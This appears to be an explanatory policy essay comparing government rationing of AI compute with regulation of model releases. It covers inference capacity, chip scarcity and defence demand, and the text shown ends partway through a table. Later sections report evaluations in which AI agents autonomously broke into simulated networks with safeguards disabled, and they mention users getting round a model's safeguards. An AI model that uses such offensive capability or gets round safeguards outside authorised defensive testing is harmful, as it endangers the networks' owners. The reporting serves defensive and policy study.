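# Government allocation of AI computing power as an alternative to regulating model releases

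## What does it mean for a government to allocate AI computing power?

Computing power, or compute, is what developers use to train and run AI models. It comes from accelerators, which are chips for AI work, most of them graphics processing units (GPUs), installed by the thousand in data centres. Compute allocation is a government decision on who gets how much compute, in what order or for what use. Release regulation, a more familiar way for states to control AI, sets rules on whether, when and to whom a developer may make a particular model available. Allocation rules instead apply to machine time, regardless of which model is running.

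People often confuse the forecast that governments will ration compute with the recommendation that they should ration it instead of controlling model releases. The forecast assumes that governments will eventually want more compute than the market leaves them. Evidence for it gives little support to the recommendation. A war, for example, could make rationing close to certain even if it were a poor way to make AI safer. The main real case so far dates from April 2026, when the White House objected to wider access to Claude Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, partly because officials feared a shortage of compute for government use.

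### Training and inference

A model is essentially a very long list of numbers. During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of data through the model and repeatedly adjusts those numbers until its outputs improve. During inference, the trained model responds to a user's question or job in tokens, which are pieces of text roughly the length of a short word.

A training run uses far more compute than any one answer. But the developer trains a model once and then runs it for as long as anybody wants it, so inference adds up. A single copy of a model may need only a few dozen chips, while a popular one needs thousands, according to Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They collected company estimates of the split: Google put inference at 60% of the energy its machine-learning work used in 2019 to 2021, and Amazon's cloud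 business put it at 90% of its workload. (Those figures predate the chatbot boom. They show that inference was already the larger share, and not much about the exact share today.)

A government short of compute usually needs it most urgently for inference, or running existing models, rather than for training new ones. For example, an agency that wants a model to search its networks for security flaws tomorrow needs time on chips that someone else is probably already using.

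### From chip to answer

Several companies are involved in providing AI computing power. One designs the accelerator chip, and another makes it. Data-centre operators then install accelerators by the thousand, with the necessary power supply, cooling and fast networking. Some operators are AI developers themselves, but more often they are cloud companies that rent machine time to developers. The developer loads a model onto the rented chips and sells access to it, commonly at a price per token.

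A state can step in at any of these links:

- At the chip, it can subsidise factories or restrict exports.
- At the data centre, it can grant or refuse building permits and connections to the power grid.
- At the cloud account, it can make the provider check who its customers are, or serve some of them before others. Cloud companies often bill by the chip-hour, so much of the metering already exists.
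- At the model service, it can tell the developer which customers to serve, and never touch a chip.

Government action takes effect much faster at some links than at others. Chip supply is hard to increase quickly, and when Sastry and colleagues wrote, even companies with multibillion-dollar budgets were waiting months or years for large orders. A factory subsidy therefore takes years to change how much compute exists, while an instruction to a cloud company can change who gets it the same day. For this reason, emergency rationing would mostly happen at the level of cloud accounts and model services.

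### How much work a stock of chips can do

Inference capacity is the amount of work that a given stock of chips can do with a given model in a given time. A simple formula gives it, with 86,400 as the number of seconds in a day:

tasks per day = accelerators × tokens per second per accelerator × 86,400 ÷ tokens per task

As an illustration, 1,000 accelerators that each produce 1,000 tokens a second would produce 86.4 billion tokens a day. If a task, such as a long piece of software work by an AI agent, uses 10 million tokens, that is enough for 8,640 tasks a day. Each task would occupy one accelerator for 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 accelerator-hours (an accelerator-hour is one accelerator in use for one hour).

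The same formula, turned round, gives the demand. An agency with 20,000 such tasks a day would need about 2,315 accelerators.

The result is an upper limit, because it assumes that every chip works every second, which no operator achieves. It also assumes a fixed number of tokens per second, but larger models generally need more compute for each token, so the capacity of the same building changes with the model it runs. A very large model runs on several accelerators at once, so the figure per accelerator is only an average.

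A rationing rule is hard to write because a government can meter accelerator-hours, but it cares about the tasks completed. If better software doubles the tokens per second, a user with a ration of 24,000 accelerator-hours a day can do twice the work, and the rule has loosened without anyone amending it. If the tasks get harder and use more tokens, the same ration covers fewer of them.

### Five forms of allocation

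The imaginary cluster of 1,000 accelerators is also a convenient place to see what a government might actually do.

The mildest option is *buying capacity*. The government rents 300 of the accelerators at the going price, gets 2,592 tasks a day, and leaves 6,048 for everybody else. It needs a budget but no special power over the supplier. Public computing schemes such as the US National AI Research Resource, the UK's AI Research Resource and the EU's EuroHPC are examples, although governments own some of that hardware outright. Sastry and colleagues point out that credits with commercial clouds are quick to hand out because the clouds already exist, but they also reinforce the power of the largest cloud companies.

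*Going first in the queue* is already coercive, because the government places a rated order, which the supplier must fill before its ordinary orders. A batch of 864 tasks would occupy the whole cluster for 2.4 hours while other customers waited. If the chips are running long jobs, going first may also require pre-emption, which means interrupting a running job to free its chips for a more urgent one. In the United States, the most likely legal basis is the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president put defence orders first.

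A government that can't accept even a short wait may prefer *holding capacity in reserve*. The government requires a set-aside, which is capacity that the supplier must hold back for government-backed orders. Setting aside 100 accelerators means 864 fewer tasks a day for the other customers, whether or not the emergency comes. The supplier could reduce that loss by lending out the idle chips to borrowers who accept that they may lose them at any moment.

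*Capping a use* means setting an allotment, a ceiling on how much computing power may go to a given use or user. For example, the government might limit video generation to 200 accelerators, or 4,800 accelerator-hours a day. A cap frees capacity but doesn't determine who gets it, so a government that wants the freed hours for itself still has to buy or claim them.

*Denying access* sets the ceiling at zero for particular users. The best-known example is the US export controls of October 2022, updated a year later, which banned the sale of the most relevant AI chips to Chinese organisations. To enforce a ban on chips, a government has to know where each chip ends up. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes how members of Congress questioned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, in the first days of December 2026 about the alleged diversion of its chips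 to China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of it.

### Where the idea comes from

The standard account of governing AI through compute is a February 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues, a group of nineteen researchers from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, several universities and elsewhere. They credit Tim Hwang with an early treatment of the subject in 2018. They argue that compute can strengthen three capacities of a government.

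*Visibility* is the ability to find out who is developing and using advanced AI. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later repealed, sought this by requiring developers to notify the government of any training run above 10^26 operations. *Allocation* is the ability to influence which AI systems people build and use by changing who has compute. *Enforcement* is the ability to respond when somebody breaks the rules. One enforcement proposal would physically limit the links between chips so that nobody could connect enough of them for a forbidden training run.

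Visibility, allocation and enforcement overlap. Withholding compute from a rule-breaker is both allocation and enforcement, and any kind of allocation requires visibility first, because officials can't ration compute without knowing how much there is.

Sastry and colleagues mostly discuss allocating compute for peacetime goals, such as supporting public health or climate research, sharing compute more fairly between countries, speeding up or slowing down AI progress overall, or running a joint international project. They say little about rationing compute for defence. The closest they come is suggesting that governments could provide subsidised inference capacity for defensive uses of AI, such as cyberdefence. They present these as options, without predicting or recommending that states ration compute, and say they disagree widely among themselves about which, if any, would be desirable.

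The more durable part of the paper is probably its explanation of why compute is governable at all. It gives four reasons:

- Compute is *detectable*. A cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and a building with that kind of power supply is hard to hide.
- It is *excludable*. Whoever holds the chip can cut a user off, and two users can't have the same chip-second. Data and algorithms are different, because anybody can copy them once they are public.
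- It is *quantifiable*. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed and memory. There is no comparable measure of the talent of a research team.
- Its *supply chain is concentrated*. In 2024 Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs, the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and TSMC depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML could build.

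These reasons are strongest for big training runs and, as Sastry and colleagues concede, weaker for inference. Finding a data centre doesn't reveal which models run inside it. A single user can do a good deal of inference on modest hardware, and once a developer has published a model's parameters for anyone to download (an open-weight model), copies can run on machines that no official has listed. So a government can plausibly steer the large, shared pools of capacity where most inference runs, but it has much less control over one determined user with a few dozen chips.

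### Release regulation in December 2026

The European Union already has binding rules on model releases, which allocation would have to replace or work alongside. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers of the most advanced models must also take measures against risks that include cyberattacks and loss of human control (Xinhua, 2026, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*). It is unclear whether the Commission can use these powers quickly, since its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before they took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

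The United States has no such law, but it has something that looks rather like one in practice. A White House executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers of models with advanced hacking abilities may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, and the company took both offline. By the end of the month, OpenAI had restricted its GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration approved (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

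In August, the Center for American Progress published *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The centre often criticises this president, so its view alone might not carry much weight, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the other side of politics, reaches the same conclusion. The legal basis is weak because a mandatory permit system would need an existing statute or a new one from Congress, as an analysis in Just Security argued in June, and the order cites no statute.

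Hashim and colleagues compare three proposals that were before Congress in early December, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any release of an advanced model, which would in effect write the administration's current practice into law. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the lightest, with no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican among its three sponsors, is the strictest. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

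The SAFE AI draft is about which models may run, except for one provision. That provision would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to stay within limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models", the most capable general-purpose models of their day. Compute is the easiest input for officials to measure, and a limit on it would be an allotment.

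## Why might a government ration computing power instead of controlling model releases?

Governments want companies to release powerful AI models, because releases bring investment, growth and a lead over rival countries. But they also want plenty of computing power for themselves in a war or a large cyberattack, when the companies' customers may already be using it. A government could hold back the models to keep computing power free, or it could allow their release and claim part of the computing power for itself.

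Spelled out, the argument for rationing has five premises:

1. The same model becomes more capable, or does more work, when it gets more inference compute.
2. Compute is rival, meaning that what one user takes another can't have, while anyone who holds a model's file can copy it.
3. The state needs a share of compute for defence.
4. Compute is scarce at the moment when the state needs it.
5. Rationing lets the state secure its share without stopping releases that it wants for economic growth or for competition with China.

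If all five are true, we can forecast that a government in an emergency will find other people's computing jobs running on the chips it wants, and will order suppliers to put its own jobs first without restricting model releases. To recommend that it do this, someone must also show that the government's work is worth more than the work it displaces, and that rationing doesn't leave a danger that a release rule would have prevented.

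Nobody seems to have published the whole argument in one place. The closest is a remark on the podcast The AI Daily Brief, quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *The White House Is Now Hoarding AI Tokens* (2026). The hosts said officials opposed wider access to Claude Mythos partly because they knew tokens were short and "didn't want other people using up the tokens". This covers the points that computing power is scarce, that one user's consumption leaves less for others, and that the government needs some itself. But the hosts were explaining why officials restricted a model, and didn't propose rationing computing power instead.

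The other parts of the argument come from people who were arguing for something else, and none of them concludes that the state should ration compute instead of controlling releases. Toby Ord and Lennart Heim, two researchers on AI governance, supply the technical premises. A Pentagon official and an OpenAI executive supply the military premise, a Washington think tank supplies evidence that compute is scarce, and the writers Dean Ball and Tyler Cowen give reasons to keep models on the market. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends Plan A, a related proposal with a different purpose, which would regulate AI chips to control AI development.

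### More work from the same model

A developer can improve a model's answers by letting it reason at greater length, which uses more inference compute on each question. OpenAI made this effect famous in September 2024 with its o1 model, whose score on a hard mathematics test rose as the company gave it more compute per question. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) estimates that ten times the inference compute improves performance about as much as 3 to 10 times the compute for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The gains often flatten out after a few orders of magnitude.

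If that rate held for two steps in a row, 100 times the inference compute would be equivalent to between 9 and 100 times the pre-training compute. This range is very wide and is based on a 2023 study by the research group Epoch AI that predates current reasoning models, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

Longer reasoning also means fewer tasks. The imaginary cluster of 1,000 accelerators could do 8,640 tasks a day at 10 million tokens each. If each task used 100 times as many tokens, the cluster could do only 86. Similarly, Ord points out that if a developer gets a new model to some level of ability by scaling up inference a hundredfold, it can run only 1% as many tasks at once as it could with an equally able model that reached that level through pre-training.

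The gains from extra inference are also uneven. Ord expects them to be largest where answers can be checked objectively, as in some mathematics and programming, and on tasks that take people a long time. Finding security flaws in software fits both descriptions, since it is slow work for people and a tester can check a suspected flaw by trying it out. Guessing what a foreign leader intends fits much less well. So a cyber-defence agency probably has more to gain from a larger share of compute than a foreign ministry does.

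The case for rationing doesn't depend on longer reasoning improving a model's abilities, because more chips would still run more copies of the model. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, Heim, then an information scientist at RAND, compared having ten times a competitor's compute to having ten times as many AI "employees". Longer reasoning also means that two users of the same released model can get quite different abilities out of it. When Ord wrote, OpenAI was already charging ten times as much for the versions that used the most inference compute.

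Inference scaling also affects the choice between the two policies. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, pointed out that most existing rules identify dangerous models by the compute used to train them. Those rules become less effective if developers improve models in other ways, and one remedy Caputo considers is monitoring inference compute. A government that did so would already have much of the information it needs to ration compute.

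Efficiency gains, however, reduce the computing power a given task needs. Heim gives the example of a task that once took 500 accelerator-hours and now takes 100. A state with a fixed job would therefore need a smaller share of the world's compute each year. Defence is rarely a fixed job, though, because the opponent's software improves as well. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute said on the podcast Faster, Please! in August 2026 that models are getting cheaper to run, but that anyone who wants to use them at scale still needs an enormous number of chips.

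### Rival chips and copyable models

Heim uses an example to explain why computing power is rivalrous. If a model that used to answer in one second now reasons for ten, it occupies the chips for ten seconds, and other users can't use that capacity during that time. The trained model, by contrast, is just a file of a few gigabytes or terabytes.

In practice, users compete for chips less directly than in Heim's example, because servers process many requests together. An additional user normally slows the others down a little before anyone is shut out. If some chips sit idle at night, a government could use them then with almost no effect on anyone else. Heim wondered whether AI companies already run their experiments at night, when fewer people use the chatbots. If they do, fewer chips are idle than customer traffic would suggest. Either way, competition for chips becomes a political problem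 only when almost all of them are in use.

After a model's file has been released or stolen, no regulator can recall it, but whoever has it still needs chips to run it. Ord argues that stolen or open-weight models become less valuable as inference takes up more of the total cost, because whoever obtains one saves only the cost of training. He makes an exception for someone who wants very good answers to a few questions, for instance about biological weapons. That person needs little compute, so a ration would hardly hinder them.

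### Which compute the state needs

Officials have said openly that they want more computing power. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in May 2026 that "compute is a bottleneck" and that the thought of running out kept him awake, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD planning to address compute ‘bottleneck’ that could hinder AI proliferation*. By then, military users had reached 20 billion tokens a day on one targeting and planning system during the air war against Iran, according to Breaking Defense (2026). In Ma (2026), *Data centers could help determine who wins the next war*, a retired general called a wartime shortage potentially "catastrophic".

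OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote to the leaders of Congress the same month to ask for "strategic compute", a dedicated supply of chips, buildings, energy and staff under government control (Lehane 2026). He argued that models improve within months while new compute takes much longer to put in place, so defenders may still be preparing for one jump in ability when the next arrives. All these people have something to gain from a bigger budget for military computing, but few would dispute that a modern military wants a lot of inference.

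It matters which kind of compute is short. American spy agencies run their secret work on classified clouds, which are physically separate from commercial ones and never connect to the public internet. In May 2026 those clouds lacked Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, so the CIA and the National Security Agency couldn't test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT there, according to a New York Times report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026). Companies can't quickly convert a commercial data centre for classified work.

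This seriously weakens the argument, because putting the CIA first in the queue at a commercial data centre gains the agency very little if it can't use classified data there. The government could claim the next deliveries of chips for its classified clouds, but it would still have to wait for the buildings, power and liquid cooling. Rationing machines that are already running would mainly help with unclassified work, such as checking widely used software for flaws or helping hospitals and power companies defend their networks.

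A government short of one kind of chip can sometimes avoid rationing by choosing a model that runs on chips it can get. The White House let the National Security Agency keep using Anthropic's Mythos, even though the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain threat. Mythos ran best on the new chips but could also run on the previous generation, which the agency could get.

### How scarce compute is

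The most detailed account of the shortage is *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In 2024 and 2025, the usual limit on new AI capacity was electricity for data centres, but CNAS found that by May 2026 it was chip manufacturing.

TSMC ran its 3-nanometre production lines, which make the most advanced AI chips, at about 70% of capacity in early 2025. By late 2025 they were running at or above 100%, partly because TSMC was postponing maintenance. Its chief executive estimated demand at about three times what the company could produce. A new factory takes two to four years to build, and customers had booked all the output of a planned plant in Arizona before construction began.

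Memory was just as scarce. Some prices for DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, rose more than 600% in 2025. The special memory in AI chips worsens the shortage because each gigabyte takes three to four times as many silicon wafers as ordinary DRAM. Microsoft still named energy as its main concern in late 2025, and a company that expects to be short of power orders fewer chips, which gives chipmakers less reason to expand.

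Computing power was scarce across the AI industry in the first half of 2026. Anthropic had outages and metered its customers' use at peak hours, and Google described itself as supply-constrained. Renting an H100, a chip from 2023, cost more than it had several years earlier, though old chips normally get cheaper. CNAS expected the shortage to last at least until the end of 2026, TSMC's chief executive expected supply to catch up in 2027, and the head of the memory maker SK Hynix said the memory shortage could continue until 2030.

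Then, in November, rents began to fall. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that contract prices for Nvidia's B300 and GB300 chips had dropped 10% in a month, for most contracts the first monthly fall on record, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. The technology writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, collected other signs:

- SpaceX, which rents out chips on a large scale, cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 per accelerator-hour to between $10 and $12.
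- Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200 chips, which SpaceX then offered to others at 23% below the market rate.
- The bank JPMorgan had estimated in June that shipments of new AI chips would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027.

The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply". A few days later, its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* cited brokers who said some developers seemed to have rented more servers than they needed.

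The fall in rents does not show that the shortage is over. Rents for B200 chips were still 48% higher than in late August, so part of the fall only reversed a recent spike. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said that prices were falling mainly for clusters of under 5,000 chips without fast connections, while large, well-connected clusters were still getting more expensive. As a seller of compute, he has reasons to exaggerate demand, but he was also trying to rent GB300 chips for SpaceX's own chatbot and would consider only machines that were already switched on, which is harder to dismiss. Price trends also differ between countries. In the region around Beijing, the monthly rent for an H100 server rose from 65,000 yuan in June to 96,000 in November, according to *AI算力持续短缺 算力租赁行业量价齐升* (2026) from 中财网, a finance site that was promoting the shares of rental companies.

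As of early December 2026, customers who can wait until next year have a fair choice of chips, but those who need a large cluster today, as a government in an emergency would, have much less. A war over Taiwan would cause a worse shortage than any in these figures, because fighting could cut off new chips from TSMC just as military demand rose.

### Keeping releases going

Release limits make it harder for a government to support a strong AI industry. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, explained in June 2026 that a new model earns most of its money in the few months before competitors catch up, so each week of delay leaves the developer less time to recover its costs (quoted in Willison, 2026). Investors in data centres also count on selling AI services to roughly the whole world, and Ball wrote that nobody builds a $100 billion data centre to serve a hundred companies on a government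 list.

Ball's point gives rationing another advantage, which he didn't spell out. If release limits discourage companies from building data centres, they also leave the state with fewer chips to use in a later emergency. A government that keeps the market open would have more chips to draw on, paid for by private companies.

After export controls led Anthropic to take two models offline, the economist Tyler Cowen listed the pressures on the US government in Marginal Revolution's *Sometimes it is hard to solve for the equilibrium*. He wrote that the government needs the main AI companies to stay in business, wants to stay ahead of China, and wants to use access to American models to gain influence abroad, which requires giving foreigners some access. In *A Dangerous Turn in AI*, he warned that the restriction could cripple AI progress. Cowen sits on an advisory board at Anthropic, though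 his list does not depend on siding with the company.

But rationing has some of the same drawbacks as release limits. A company that loses a tenth of its chips to the government has to serve fewer customers, raise its prices or do less research. If investors expect the state to claim capacity whenever it is most valuable, they will build less of it. The case for rationing over release limits is therefore strongest when rationing is rare and short, and the government pays properly for what it takes. A permanent set-aside would have effects much closer to those of release limits.

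Officials have also shown little sign of preferring to ration compute. In April and again in June 2026 they restricted who could use particular models, and Leicht's *Locked Down* describes selective access as the general direction of policy. One reason is that much of their worry was not about capacity. The June controls followed reports that users had got round a model's safeguards, a problem that prioritizing access to compute would not have fixed. Restricting a model is probably also more convenient, because it saves the compute that excluded customers would have used and takes one instruction to one company, with no meters or priority lists. The least certain part of the forecast is therefore that rationing would replace release controls, since a worried government can do both.

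### Why not just buy it?

The most obvious objection to all this is that a rich state can pay for compute like everybody else. The sums are large but manageable. According to the SemiAnalysis figures, buyers in early December could book 20,000 GB300 chips for use from February 2027. At $10 to $12 per accelerator-hour, which is about what SpaceX's big customers were paying for Blackwell chips, a year's rent comes to roughly $1.9 billion:

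20,000 accelerators × 8,760 hours × $11 ≈ $1.93 billion

In May, the White House approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy chips for the spy agencies, subject to congressional approval, and it was moving another $800 million from other budgets to get some capacity sooner. Five big technology companies alone planned almost $700 billion of capital spending in 2026, so the government would be a sizeable buyer of chips but far from the largest.

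The usual reply is that buying computing power takes too long once others have contracted for it. This was a strong argument for most of 2026, because AI companies and large cloud providers had reserved nearly all new chips under contracts of up to five years, and CNAS described additional production of wafers and memory as "unavailable at any price". Existing chips are available at some price, since a company renting them can always sublet if somebody pays enough. But the government would have to find willing companies and negotiate with them during the emergency.

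By December the reply had become narrower, and the argument was about how many weeks it would take to get compute. The booking for February meant a wait of about two months. SpaceX's leases with its big tenants allow either side to leave on 90 days' notice, so the government could try to take over one of those leases in three months. The air war against Iran lasted 38 days. Anyone who had started looking for compute on the first day of the war would have received it after the last strike, whereas an order to a cloud provider can take effect the same day.

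That head start is the strongest argument for rationing, but a government can get most of it by buying computing power earlier. American policy has leaned toward early investment. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs agencies to get high-security computing facilities built for future AI systems, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that builders could construct such facilities now, with proven technology. For classified work, building ahead is close to the only option, because a government can't get a secure data centre built in a week, even with more money or an emergency order.

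For everything else, the difficulty is what to do with the machines in the meantime. Lehane compares strategic compute to the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency stock of oil. The comparison is useful up to a point, but unused accelerator-hours can't be saved for later as oil can, and Nvidia releases a better chip about once a year. A stockpile of idle chips would be very wasteful, and after a few years it might not run the newest models at all.

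The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technology and security, also urged the Pentagon to establish a Strategic Compute Reserve (SCSP, 2026). If the government bought its share by contract, the chips wouldn't have to sit idle. As with a set-aside, a cloud company could rent them to customers who agreed to give them up when the government needed them. The government would still displace those customers, but it would have paid for the right to do so, and they would have received a discount for accepting the risk.

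The option of buying computing power in advance weakens the recommendation to ration it more than the forecast that governments will. If a government can foresee that it will need compute in a war, it makes sense to sign the contracts now and keep compulsory rationing for needs it failed to foresee. But it may not do so, because contracts cost money every year, even in peacetime, while under an emergency order the displaced customers bear much of the cost. The spy agencies had a shortage in 2026 partly because they hadn't set aside enough in earlier budgets for facilities that could run the new chips.

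## How much computing power do military and cyber defence need?

A government can buy computing power in advance only if it can roughly predict how much it will need. No government publishes a total, but prices, token counts and test results allow rough estimates. These estimates suggest that cyber defence routinely needs little computing power compared with what AI companies already sell, but that an emergency could multiply that need many times for a few days.

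### What defenders use inference for

Searching code for flaws is the best-documented use. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations its Mythos Preview model for defensive work. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, the freely available programs that support much of the internet. By May the scans had produced 23,019 suspected flaws, 6,202 of them rated high or critical, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic*. The company and six outside firms checked 1,752 of the serious ones and confirmed that more than 90% were real. This kind of search is easy to scale up because a separate copy of the model can scan each project.

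Defenders also use models to attack their own networks, so that they can find weaknesses before somebody else does. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, tried this for two weeks on a staging copy of its own research platform that held no real data. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how an AI agent started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data. One model found a five-step route that the engineers thought routine review would probably have missed. It used less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000. Having a model read the source code was the quickest method to start but took the most staff time overall, because experienced engineers had to separate the serious reports from the harmless ones.

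Once someone has confirmed a flaw, a model can write a patch and test whether it fixes the flaw without breaking anything else. Companies used Anthropic's Claude Security tool to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, according to Techzine.

Unlike the other uses, monitoring network traffic never stops. A security team collects logs of what happens on its network and investigates whatever looks odd. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested models on 31 questions about two staged incidents (a defaced website and a ransomware attack) and let them search the logs for answers. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, earned 93.9% of the points for less than a dollar a question. At a dollar each, a million such investigations a day would cost $365 million a year.

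Extra compute did little to improve log investigations. When Kassianik and colleagues doubled the spending limit of a cheaper model, DeepSeek v4 Flash, from $2.10 to $4.20 a question, its score rose only from 73.0% to 73.9%. Success depended on choosing the right searches. Extra compute helped more on a set of hacking puzzles, where the same model solved 76.1% with a limit of $0.80 and 86.4% with $2.10. The absolute scores on the log questions are probably too high, because the incidents are old and public, and some models could answer many of the questions without looking at the logs. A government that wants to watch more networks needs more compute, but it gains little from letting each investigation run longer.

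### Military and intelligence use

Armed forces and spy agencies use models to translate and summarise intercepted messages, sort through images, draft plans, suggest targets and do ordinary office work. Some military AI makes little use of data centres. A drone that recognises a vehicle, for example, usually does so with a small onboard chip.

Published user numbers and contract values are large. The Pentagon's digital and AI office signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in the summer of 2025. Maven Smart System, a Palantir product, puts satellite images, drone video and other reports on one map to help officers choose targets. It had more than 20,000 users by May 2025, according to Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. That month the Pentagon raised the ceiling of Palantir's contract to almost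 $1.3 billion. By the department's count, GenAI.mil, a chatbot service open to about three million Pentagon staff, had 1.1 million users by February 2026, two months after it started.

None of this gives the number of chips, because a contract also pays for software and engineers, and a user may ask one question a month. Token counts are more useful. At the round figure of 1,000 tokens a second, one accelerator produces 86.4 million tokens a day, so the 20 billion a day that one military system reached during the Iran war would have needed:

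20 billion tokens ÷ 86.4 million tokens per accelerator ≈ 231 accelerators

If a large model processed only 100 tokens a second per accelerator, about 2,300 accelerators would be needed. Even that is a small cluster by commercial standards. The true number could be higher at the busiest hours, since officers don't spread their questions evenly over the day. It could also be lower, since many of the tokens were probably input, which takes less compute than output.

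Office work could need far more. If each of those 1.1 million GenAI.mil users gave an AI agent one task of 10 million tokens a day, the department would need about 127,000 accelerators. Nobody has reported use on that scale, but the largest part of future military demand could come from routine work such as procurement forms and briefing slides, which would hardly justify taking chips from a hospital. A government that asks for priority for "defence" should have to specify which of these uses it means.

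### A simulated company network for $168

The best recent evidence on the cost of testing a network comes from AISI, which published results on 1 December 2026 from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range (a simulated network that a model has to break into without human help). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 attempts. The median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from July, failed every time.

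Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. AISI had left a weak route for models to discover in its earlier cyber ranges, but it planted none in this one, so the models had to find flaws that the builders didn't know about (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools.

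The test had several limits, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out in some detail:

- AISI switched off the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use.
- The network had automated security controls but no security team watching and responding.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended, though no login credentials.
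- The network was smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users.

The missing safeguards, absent security team and extra access are serious problems for judging whether a criminal could do the same to a real company, but they matter much less for estimating what a defender would spend. A government agency could probably get a version of the model with fewer refusals, since OpenAI already offers one to approved security users. It can tell its own security staff to let the test run. Professional testers also often start inside the network on purpose, to see how far an intruder would get. The most important limitation for the estimate is the network's small size.

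AISI has also measured how success depends on the token budget. In April, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, an easier range of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts in AISI's tests. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model could finish that range with fewer than 30 million tokens. Models solved about 8% of AISI's narrower hacking tasks only after the budget reached 10 million tokens, and some of those took up to 50 million.

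Another of its measures is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. For the best models, this was about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million, so 20 times as many tokens allowed tasks 7 times as long. As a rough rule, an agent uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. On the illustrative accelerator, 30 million tokens take about 8 hours and a billion take about 278 hours.

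Demand is hard to forecast because it can grow as models improve. An agency had no reason to pay for a billion-token search when models stopped making progress after 5 million tokens, but it will want to pay for one once a model can make use of the whole budget.

### From one network to 100,000

Suppose a government wants to test every company that supplies its armed forces. The US cybersecurity agency CISA counts more than 100,000 companies in the American defence industry. One successful attack shows that a network is open, but the defender also wants to find the other ways in, check each repair and test again whenever somebody changes the system. A hundred tests a year, or about two a week, seems generous. The bill would be:

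100,000 networks × 100 tests × $168 = $1.68 billion

That is about a tenth of Anthropic's $17 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). It is also less than a fifth of the $9 billion that the White House approved for the spy agencies' chips. A rich state could pay for the whole programme out of an ordinary budget.

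The sum can be turned into chips by assuming that the whole price went on renting accelerators at $11 an hour. That gives about 153 million accelerator-hours. It is probably too many, since the developer's price also covers its other costs and any profit. How many chips the government needs at once then depends on how quickly it wants the results:

| Time allowed for all 10 million tests | Accelerators needed |
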